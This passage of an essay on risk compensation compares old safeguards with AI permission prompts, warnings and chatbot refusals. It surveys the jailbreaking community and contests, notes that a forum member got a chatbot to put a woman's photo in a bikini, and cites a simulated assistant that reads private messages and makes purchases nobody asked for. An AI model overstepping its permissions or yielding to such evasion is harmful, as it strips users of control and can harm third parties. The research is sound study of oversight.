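The increased share of poisonings from open bottles is weaker evidence that people changed their habits than it seems. Suppose that out of every 100 poisonings, 41 came from open bottles and 59 from closed ones. If the caps then prevented 28% of the closed-bottle cases and nobody changed their habits, open bottles would account for 49% of the remaining poisonings. Effective caps would therefore produce the shift that Viscusi observed. The rise in poisonings from other painkillers also has another possible explanation, since paracetamol was replacing aspirin in many homes. Viscusi tried to allow for changes in sales, but his estimate depends on having done so correctly.

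Later studies of deaths are much more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which is in charge of the packaging rules, estimated in 1996 that they had cut children's deaths from prescription medicines by about 45%. In 2002 he estimated a reduction of about a third for aspirin. He had to project what would have happened without the rules, and his employer had an interest in the answer. Still, deaths are a better measure than reported poisonings, many of which involve a child who swallowed a tablet or two and came to no harm. A cap that slows a child down may well reduce the dose even if it doesn't prevent the incident.

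The lulling effect could be real but smaller than the benefit. Viscusi's idea that trust can extend to unprotected products is the part that matters most for AI, because a person who learns to rely on one chatbot's filter may also trust a product that has none. His data don't establish that this happened with medicines.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software interrupts doctors when they order a medicine that might harm the patient, for example because it interacts with another one. Doctors usually carry on with the order. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

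The review attributes the overrides mostly to faults in the alerts. Too many are irrelevant to the patient, such as a warning about a drug combination that she has taken safely for years. They also interrupt at the wrong moment and are poorly explained. Karen Nanji and colleagues checked this in 2014 by having clinicians judge a sample of overrides by doctors outside hospital. The doctors had overridden about 53% of the alerts. About half of those overrides were appropriate, and the rest were not. A doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings is likely to dismiss the next one before finishing it, much as programmers do with permission prompts in coding agents.

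Making an alert harder to override brings back the problem of the interlock, because it also stops people who have a good reason to proceed. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that nearly blocked doctors from ordering a dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic. Doctors who saw it dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% for doctors in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

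Factory workers do the same with machine guards, which are covers and switches that stop a machine when someone reaches in. In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers published a survey in which safety specialists and others in industry estimated that people had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. This is close to the figure for the interlock, but it comes from estimates, not inspections. People defeated the devices mainly because the work went faster without them and because some jobs, such as setting up the machine or finding a fault, were hard to do with them in place. Designers following ISO 14119, the international standard for such devices, are now expected to consider why workers might want to defeat them.

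These people aren't necessarily angry. A machinist who bypasses a guard to see what the tool is doing may not object to safety rules in general, and would leave the guard alone if it had a window in the right place.

### Wanting what is forbidden

Some people get angry, which the psychologist Jack Brehm tried to explain in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). Brehm argued that people feel reactance, the urge to recover a lost freedom, only if they believed they had that freedom. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat to it is greater or seems to signal further losses. People may then do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn hostile towards whoever forbade it.

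In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues asked students to rate some records and promised them a choice of one to keep. When the students learned that one record was no longer available, they tended to rate it more highly than before. Michael Mazis and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory after Miami banned detergents containing phosphates. Women in Miami rated phosphate detergents as more effective than did women in Tampa, where they were still on sale. Reactance predicts this difference, but the women in Miami had also had to try the substitutes and may have discovered that phosphates cleaned better.

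The theory helps explain the fury about the interlock. Most Americans in 1973 took for granted that they could drive unbelted, and the device threatened that freedom every time they turned the key. The theory may also help explain why the fury about belt laws faded. Kristin Laurin and colleagues reported in 2012 that people resented a restriction when they thought it might still be avoided, but tended to talk themselves into liking it when it was certain to take effect.

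Warnings and age ratings may also attract the people they are meant to keep away. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found in 1996 that warning labels made violent television programmes more appealing to students, while labels that only described the content did not. In 2009 Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues gave 310 Dutch children and teenagers descriptions of invented video games. Age labels and labels for violent content made the games more attractive, even to seven- and eight-year-olds.

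Other researchers have not found this. Peter Christenson reported in 1992 that adolescents liked music albums slightly less when they had a parental advisory label. Jordy Gosselt and colleagues ran two large experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2012, and found no general attraction to media with restrictive ratings. In a 2023 meta-analysis of content warnings, which alert people to distressing material they are about to see, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that the warnings did not reliably deter people from looking and sometimes made them more likely to look.

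The forbidden-fruit effect therefore appears in some experiments and not in others, so it isn't safe to assume either that it will occur or that it won't. Most of these studies also measured how much people said they wanted something, usually a title or description they would never see again. A fifteen-year-old who says an 18-rated game sounds exciting still has to get hold of it. There is stronger evidence that warnings fail to deter people than that they attract them.

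### Objecting and working around

Drivers may disable a seat-belt interlock because they object to the government making them buckle up or because the strap rubs their neck. A better strap would satisfy only the second group. Westefeld and Phillips found that 75% of drivers who reported no discomfort wore a belt, compared with 35% of those who reported the most. Some drivers may have complained about comfort because they disliked belts for other reasons, but the gap is large enough that comfort very probably mattered.

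The National Academies make a similar distinction among people who don't always wear belts. In a survey, about a fifth of drivers were part-time users, who mostly went without a belt because they forgot, were in a hurry or had only a short way to go. About 4% rarely or never wore one, and they more often cited personal freedom and resentment of authority. In interviews, 71% of drivers who rarely or never wore a belt called an interlock on the gears unacceptable. This group also crashes more often than other drivers, so the drivers who most need a belt device are also the most likely to resist it.

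About one in nine of those who bypassed the interlock said they objected to the government forcing people to buckle up. President Ford gave the same reason for ending it. Nuisances such as groceries and sore necks, which he didn't mention, gave people a reason to tamper and seem to have caused most of the anger too, but politicians can more easily justify a vote on principle.

Ruth, the programmer who turned off her permission prompts, is like the machinist. She doesn't object to safety, and she might have kept the prompts on if they had appeared only when something was at stake. The man who wanted to get into his ex-wife's email doesn't fit either description. Hardly anybody in 1974 wanted to be unbelted for its own sake, but he wants exactly what he was refused. A politer refusal might make him less angry, but it wouldn't give him a reason to stop trying.

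## Do people check AI less carefully when they feel protected?

A programmer with a sandbox is about the closest AI equivalent of a driver with a seat belt, and researchers could test both in similar ways. They could tell half the users of an AI product that a filter or a human reviewer had already checked its answers, tell the other half nothing, and count how many planted mistakes each half missed. Very few experiments resemble this. Most test warnings, which are meant to make people more careful, or labels that identify AI-generated content. Studies of coding agents and driver assistance are more realistic, but they usually lack a good comparison group.

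### Telling people about a safeguard

In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a label certifying that an auditor had checked them. People said they would trust the labelled systems more and be more willing to use them, even for important decisions. The extra trust is reasonable if the audit was sound, and the study doesn't show that people would check the labelled systems' answers less.

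In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured what 113 Americans from outside the software industry did while supervising a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some people had to approve every action. Others had an automatic check that let some harmless actions through and left the rest for them to decide. Another group wrote four rules beforehand, which set whether the assistant could go ahead freely, had to ask, or was forbidden to act when spending, sending, deleting or reading private information.

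| | Approved every action | Automatic check | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All unrequested actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who had the automatic check approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, as we would expect if it had made them complacent, but chance could easily explain the six-point gap.

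The people who wrote their own rules did much worse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. The 67% is somewhat misleading, because anyone who had ruled out an action never saw a prompt for it. But the last row includes every unrequested action, even those the rules blocked, and the gap is still 20 points.

Perhaps these people felt that writing the rules had dealt with the risk. That would be a form of risk compensation, but the three groups rated their sense of control similarly, which counts against it. The people who wrote rules may instead have seen each prompt as a sign that the assistant was behaving properly, since it was following their rules. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, and no real money or messages were at stake.

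A feature meant to help users check an AI's answers can also reassure them. Citations make a chatbot's sources easier to look up, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

A warning might have a similar effect if people thought that reading it protected them enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, some saw one that said only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings added a sentence about the harm this can do.

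The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reducing its influence, and worry that such labels offer a false sense of protection. The evidence that the warnings didn't reduce its influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant but is close in size to the smaller of the effects on trust. Willingness to make amends hardly changed. Despite the worry about false protection, nothing in the results suggests that the warnings made anyone easier to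 influence.

Warnings may work better when they concern a particular answer. In a 2024 study, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared during ordinary chatbot use and pointed out risks such as overconfidence and flattery. Of 45 people who tried them, 38 reported becoming more cautious while still finding AI useful, and their overall trust did not measurably change. But people who know they are testing a safety tool may feel they ought to report being more careful.

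### What a missing label suggests

A warning on one item can make people trust the unmarked items around it more. When a website marks some false headlines as false, readers may assume that fact-checkers have approved the others. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper.

In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one. The drop was about twice as large as the rise, so if both effects stayed the same size, a website would have to mark about a third of its false headlines before the warnings did more good than harm. The sizes would probably change, because readers who rarely see a warning have less reason to think that anybody has checked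 the rest. However, the effect on unmarked items seems to persist even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

Labels on AI-generated images carry an extra risk of misunderstanding because they show how an image was made, not whether the story with it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. People seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true.

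This resembles the lulling effect that Viscusi proposed for medicine bottles, where parents who trusted safety caps became careless with bottles that had none. The label protects people only against AI images, yet it made them trust other images more. They may have been checking images as carefully as before, but looking for the wrong thing.

Platforms can also fail to label AI images, because most rely on the people who post the images to label them, and somebody who wants to deceive has a reason not to. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under European law, cites research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that was unlabelled.

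Even when a label makes people doubt a text, it may not make the text less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people rated a text about a policy as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI, but their support for the policy did not significantly change. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labelled as coming from an AI model, labelled as coming from a human expert, or not labelled. Similarly, in the chatbot study, trust fell but behaviour hardly changed.

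Something like the implied truth effect could also happen inside a single product. If a chatbot flags some of its answers as uncertain, a user may think the others have been checked, and if a coding agent asks permission for some commands, a programmer may assume the rest are harmless. Experiments on headlines and images make this plausible, but we can't infer from them how large the effect would be.

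### Clicking "approve"

There is much more data on permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

Users also make lasting exceptions to the prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

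People might approve more because they have come to trust the agent, because they are tired of clicking, or because the agent is good enough to leave alone. These explanations can all be true of the same person. Tired users need fewer prompts, users with misplaced trust need better information about what can go wrong, and users whose confidence is justified may not need help.

Anthropic favours the fairly reassuring explanation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

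That is plausible, but experienced users probably also give the agent longer tasks, and a longer turn offers more opportunities to interrupt. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much (17%). A programmer who interrupts because the agent has misunderstood the database is paying attention, but she may still miss a dangerous command. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, and some may have been more trusting from the start.

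Some evidence suggests that the confidence is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. So people who approve an action without checking it usually lose nothing by doing so.

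But a user who has good reason to trust an agent in general can still wrongly approve a dangerous command. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. This looks like fatigue, though it could also be trust, because someone who has seen fifty harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests for permission. Plans appear less often, and a user may reject one because she prefers another approach, so the figures don't measure the same kind of caution. Still, they suggest that people pay attention when the decision affects whether they get the result they want.

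In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. They also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review among their first reviews and 0.79 among their latest.

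Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a rational increase in trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection. If the agents' code improved, even a reviewer who read every line would have fewer mistakes to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly. The reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests were piling up rather than because reviewers spent the extra time reading.

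Many developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Many of the careful reviewers were evidently willing to check the agent's work, but they checked the code it produced and not the actions it took along the way.

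Ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users are more likely both to hear about incidents and to get tired of prompts. Telling developers about more incidents probably wouldn't make them much more careful.

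In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about permissions, and about a third of the 107 who answered said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of working faster. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, people save their attention for the riskier requests. That is a reasonable way to cope with too many prompts, but the paid testers show that it can fail badly.

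Fatigue and trust probably both lead people to check AI less carefully, and much of the trust is deserved. Measuring how much of it is deserved would require counting accidents per task as users gain experience, because approval rates alone are not enough.

### Sandboxes and undo buttons

None of this shows that safeguards make people relax, because people could also get used to an agent with no protection. A better test of risk compensation is whether people with more protection take less care than people with less.

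Three of the 18 people whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to permission requests when the agent was working in a controlled environment such as a sandbox. In the survey, 82% of respondents were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 55% were more likely to do so when safeguards limited risky actions. This is risk compensation in the ordinary sense, since the protection leads people to allow more. It may also be sensible, because a mistake inside a sandbox usually does less harm. The danger is in whatever the sandbox doesn't cover, such as a password that the agent is allowed to use.

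By contrast, the other survey, by Wu and colleagues, found no significant association between how much independence developers gave their agents for various kinds of work and which safeguards they used, in any of 110 comparisons. Developers who restricted their agent's access should have given it more independence if safeguards made them much bolder, or if they prudently added safeguards when giving it more independence. However, a survey of 203 people can easily miss a modest association.

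Anthropic's data allow a rough estimate of Evans's feedback parameter *f*, which is −1 when people cancel a safeguard's whole benefit. Based on the experiment with paid testers, replacing manual approval with Claude Code's automatic check should have prevented about 87% of the harm that got past people. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, which is 62% lower. Compared with the expected 87%, that would put *f* at about −0.3.

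This estimate is very uncertain because users chose which mode to work in and flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Real programmers also probably catch more than paid testers. If so, the expected benefit was smaller, and *f* is closer to zero or even positive. Teams that adopted the automatic check produced about 25% more finished code changes, which could mean they gave the agent more to do. Even so, there is no sign in the figures that people became careless enough to cancel out the protection.

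A similar worry applies to the companies that build agents. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that automatic rollback, which undoes an agent's mistakes, could encourage careless design. An agent has to decide whether it understands what the user wants well enough to act without asking. Asking too often annoys people, so a developer who knows mistakes are easy to undo may let the agent guess more. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in real systems.

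More guessing might be fine for actions the agent can fully undo. If it books the wrong table and cancels a second later, the user loses very little. The argument is stronger when some steps are irreversible. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat and a security check then stops the application, so the user loses the deposit. A developer who set the agent's level of caution with cancelled bookings in mind would have set it too low for this case. The developer also gains from fewer annoying prompts while the user loses the money, so this is closer to moral hazard than to a driver speeding up in a safer car.

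### Drivers who look away

Driver assistance has the longest record of people supervising a machine that usually gets things right. Drivers pay less attention as they get used to it. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed twenty drivers for a month, half of them in a car that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, those ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. They were also about twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance. With only ten drivers, these figures are imprecise, but a later IIHS study of 29 people in Volvos also found them much more likely to look at their phones or eat when the assistance was on.

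These drivers were reacting to the assistance, not to the system that monitored them. When a car stays in its lane by itself for an hour, the driver has little to do, so attention wanders even if the driver doesn't feel any safer. It is therefore hard to tell whether boredom or trust caused the inattention, just as it is hard to separate fatigue from trust among programmers. IIHS and an affiliated institute reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Inattention may be offsetting a safety benefit, or the benefit may have been small to begin with.

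The monitoring can change behaviour too. In another IIHS study, fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. After the first week, drivers were 64% less likely to respond so slowly that a warning escalated. But the longer people used the system, the sooner they went back to other activities once a warning stopped.

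So the drivers had learned to satisfy the monitor, but not necessarily to watch the road. They may have been relying on it to tell them when to look up. That would be risk compensation, because the safeguard would be making them less attentive. But the study had no group of drivers with the monitor turned off, so we can't tell whether they would have looked away just as often without warnings.

About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A monitor that warns people who are already complying gives them a reason to get rid of it, as did the interlock that treated a bag of groceries as a passenger. By 2018 a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a device that suppressed the reminders, and NHTSA ordered it to stop. Nobody knows how many drivers use such products.

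A driver who buys a device to defeat the monitor may have wanted to look at a phone all along, whereas a driver whose attention drifts may fully intend to watch the road and will look up when the car issues a warning. Better reminders can help the distracted driver, but they may make the one who bought the device more determined to defeat the monitor. Police reports and crash statistics often don't distinguish between the two, because they record only that the driver didn't react.

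That makes it hard to judge Tesla's recall. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Cars that had received it were still crashing, and owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse that part.

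Crashes after an update don't prove that it failed, since even a very good safeguard wouldn't prevent every crash. A proper test would compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and would also measure how attentive the drivers were. The complaint about opting in doesn't depend on crash statistics, because the drivers most likely to refuse a stricter monitor are presumably the ones who most need it.

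In early 2026 Tesla dropped the name Autopilot from its marketing in California, after a judge found the name misleading. A more modest name might help drivers who overestimate the car, but it will do little about those who know the rules and fall asleep anyway. The NBC News investigation into sleeping Tesla drivers came out in September 2026, nearly three years after the recall, and prompted a lawmaker to demand federal action.

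## Who tries to get round chatbot refusals, and why?

Many of the people who try to get round a chatbot's refusals enjoy doing it, whereas most owners who disabled the seat belt interlock simply found it a nuisance. Getting round refusals now has its own forums, celebrities and contests with prize money. But in the best available data, most people who are refused write nothing more in that conversation, and only about 2% respond with anything like a jailbreak.

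### From screenshots to banned forums

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of it breaking its own rules. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 of these people, held in December 2022 and January 2023. The paper compares the activity to older pastimes, such as removing Apple's restrictions from early iPhones. Hacking a phone took specialised knowledge, but anyone who can write can try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, cited in the paper, people with no training in computing also succeeded.

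The group was tiny at first, with at most a dozen active people on Twitter by one interviewee's estimate. They swapped ideas in group chats and had no agreed name for what they were doing. Suggestions ranged from "prompt engineering" to "alchemy", and some called it red teaming, a military term for testing defences by playing the enemy.

Jailbreaking grew quickly. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 28 accounts whose owners had kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. By late 2025, the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 229,000 users. The best-known jailbreaker, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, was on *Time* magazine's 2025 list of the most influential people in AI.

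Companies also began paying for jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of filters and paid four winners a total of $55,000. The security company Gray Swan ran a contest that spring in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules.

Other companies became less tolerant of jailbreaking. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, apparently without warning its members. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X would forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service from January 2026, that users who did it could lose their accounts, and that the code-sharing site GitHub was removing collections of prompts. PiunikaWeb thought the changes looked coordinated, but the only evidence it gives is that they came close together.

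Reddit said that the forum had broken its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. According to WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, one member had posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version with her in a bikini, and another member supplied it. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED pointed them out.

Many of the forum's members moved to the chat service Discord, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms that no single company can close. The ban may have made jailbreaks harder for casual visitors to find, and it did make the community harder for outsiders to observe. A fall in public posts after December 2025 would therefore not show that fewer people were trying to jailbreak chatbots.

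### Fun, work, grievance and harm

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked chatbots in their own time, just for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Many were curious about what the model would do, and one described getting trapped for an hour or two in something he hadn't really meant to try. Another made it a game and challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers.

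Attention from other people also motivated interviewees. They mentioned the credit they got for adding something new to the discussion, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. Many worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control.

Some people try to get round refusals because it is their job, or because they hope it will become one. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* includes professional testers, academics and a man who wanted to be hired. Professional testing has grown since then. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said their employers' priorities and new legal requirements had helped draw them into the work. Security companies also test chatbots and publicise what they find. The News International's *ChatGPT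 safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) describes how OpenAI added safeguards after a British start-up got prohibited images out of ChatGPT. Governments test chatbots too. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office reports that its testers got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots that spring.

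None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm. This is unsurprising, because the researchers looked for people who shared their results openly, and fraudsters have good reasons not to post their methods or talk to academics. Inie and colleagues also define red teaming as non-malicious, so their conclusion that red teamers mean no harm is partly true by definition. The bikini request shows that at least some people in the same forums did want something harmful, though nobody knows what share of attempts they account for.

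The interviews also took place before most people had used a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about users who never meant to test anything. The woman recovering from breast surgery, for example, wanted a drawing of her scar and had no interest in the limits of image generators. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit discussions of AI products and found that filters blocked a great deal of malicious material, but that users were often frustrated by the filters' mistakes and the lack of help afterwards. The policies it reviewed, from 14 companies, were usually vague about how to appeal.

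Users of Sora, OpenAI's app for generating videos, had similar complaints. One had tried and failed to make an "innocent video", and others objected that the rules kept changing or that there was no appeal. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) concludes that many of them objected to unexplained moderation more than to moderation itself. The same community treated the filters as puzzles to solve but criticised members whose videos it thought unethical, so people who evade a company's rules may still have ethical rules of their own. But the study relies on comments that users chose to post, and people whose videos went through without trouble had less reason to comment.

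### Two ways of being stricter

A company can make a safeguard stricter by blocking more kinds of request, or by making the same blocks harder to get round. The two changes would probably affect people's motives differently. The entries below are judgements, since no experiment has tested them.

| Motive | If the safeguard blocks more | If it is harder to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and play | Slightly stronger, with more limits to explore | Weaker for casual players, stronger for enthusiasts |
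| Status | Little change | Stronger, because success is rarer |
| Objection to censorship | Stronger | Little change |
| Frustrated legitimate need | Stronger, and more people have it | Unchanged, but more people give up or go elsewhere |
| Professional testing | Stronger, with more to test | Stronger, if companies pay more |
| Intent to harm | Little change | Unchanged, but fewer attempts are worth the effort |

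The interviewees typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. If an attack took a week, most people playing for fun would presumably stop, and those who carried on would have more to boast about. Making a safeguard harder to beat should therefore reduce the number of people who try, but raise the average skill and determination of those who remain.

Blocking more requests gives people like the woman with the scar a reason to look for a jailbreak, and may persuade others that the company is censoring them. Reactance should also be stronger when people can no longer do something they could do the day before, as some Sora users complained had happened to them. The extra blocking doesn't affect the man who wants to get into his ex-wife's email, because the chatbot already refuses him.

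### Counting attempts

The number of jailbreak prompts in circulation doesn't measure how common evasion is. A prompt on a public website may have had a million users or none. Liu and colleagues, whose work Inie and colleagues discuss, analysed 78 prompts from one such site, but their sample only reflects what the site had collected. In the Gray Swan contest, each person made about 900 attempts on average because they could win prize money. The number of prompts can also rise when evasion gets harder, because people write new prompts to replace those that stop working when a company fixes a weakness.

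OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports that describe accounts they banned, for fraud or hacking for example. These reports are good evidence that malicious users exist, but they are mostly case studies and generally don't give the share of all conversations that involved an attempt at evasion.

Records of ordinary conversations are more useful. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer, moderation software flagged 3% of requests as unsafe in the data up to January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). *EvalTree* (2025) found 4.7% with a newer version of the software, and noted that the true figure should be higher because the software misses many cases. However, these figures cover unsafe requests whether or not the user tried to get round a refusal. The man who asks about his ex-wife's email has made an unsafe request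 even if he accepts the refusal.

Counting conversations can also mislead about how many people are involved, because a few persistent people can produce many conversations. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed about 354,000 conversations with 15 models, from two public collections. One group of 20,690 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, chosen because the first message looked at least slightly risky, came from 1,017 internet addresses.

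Refusals are fairly rare in ordinary use. In general traffic from WildChat, a research project that gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, 4.2% of GPT-4o's replies in 2024 and 1.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's in 2025 were refusals. These figures count replies in which the model said it was unable to do something as well as those in which it objected.

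### After the refusal

Kireyev also looked at what people wrote after a model refused their first message. The table covers about 22,200 such refusals, all of messages that looked at least slightly risky. It combines the paper's count of refusals with its classification of the 3,046 conversations that continued.

| What the user did next in the same conversation | Per 100 refusals |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing more | 86 |
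| Repeated or reworded the request | 7 |
| Tried something like a jailbreak | 2 |
| Sent a blank message | 2 |
| Changed the subject | 1 |
| Complained | 1 |
| Anything else | Less than 1 |

The paper reports that, of the people who wrote again after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and about 20% tried a jailbreak. Those percentages exclude blank messages and, more importantly, the large majority of people who wrote nothing. Across all refusals, the share that led to a jailbreak attempt is closer to one in forty than the one in five that the 20% might suggest.

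Users who write nothing more after a refusal haven't necessarily given up, because they can start a new conversation, and there are signs that many did. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat conversations, Kireyev paired refused messages with nearly identical ones that the model had answered, and about four in five pairs came from a single internet address. Some people were evidently sending much the same message repeatedly in separate conversations. Others may have turned to a search engine or to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which wouldn't appear in any chatbot's log.

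People also stop writing after getting a good answer, so the 86% doesn't measure how many the refusal drove away. To estimate that, Kireyev used the partial randomness of a model's replies. The same model will sometimes refuse a message and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, which comes close to a natural experiment. For about half of the groups with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that people would write again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The effect was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The paper's figures imply that about 34% of the people it refused would have written again if it had answered, but only about 17% did.

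In the other groups, the effect was too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. With GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to increase the share of people who kept talking by about 8 points, but the margin of error was very wide because some people appeared in the data many times. When Kireyev compared only messages from different people, the increase shrank to about 2 points. The most likely explanation is that this group included some very persistent users who tried to get past refusals.

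Refusals lowered GPT-4o's user retention by 7.6 points in general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky messages. The margins of error overlap, but we would expect a smaller drop in the risky sample if people with riskier requests are harder to deter.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, who are probably more likely than most to attempt a jailbreak. But someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its conversations. The data are only in English and run from 2023 to mid-2025, so they don't show how people treat the models of late 2026. On an ordinary product, people might try to evade fewer than 2% of refusals, or more if many attempts happen in a new conversation.

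### How much people dislike being refused

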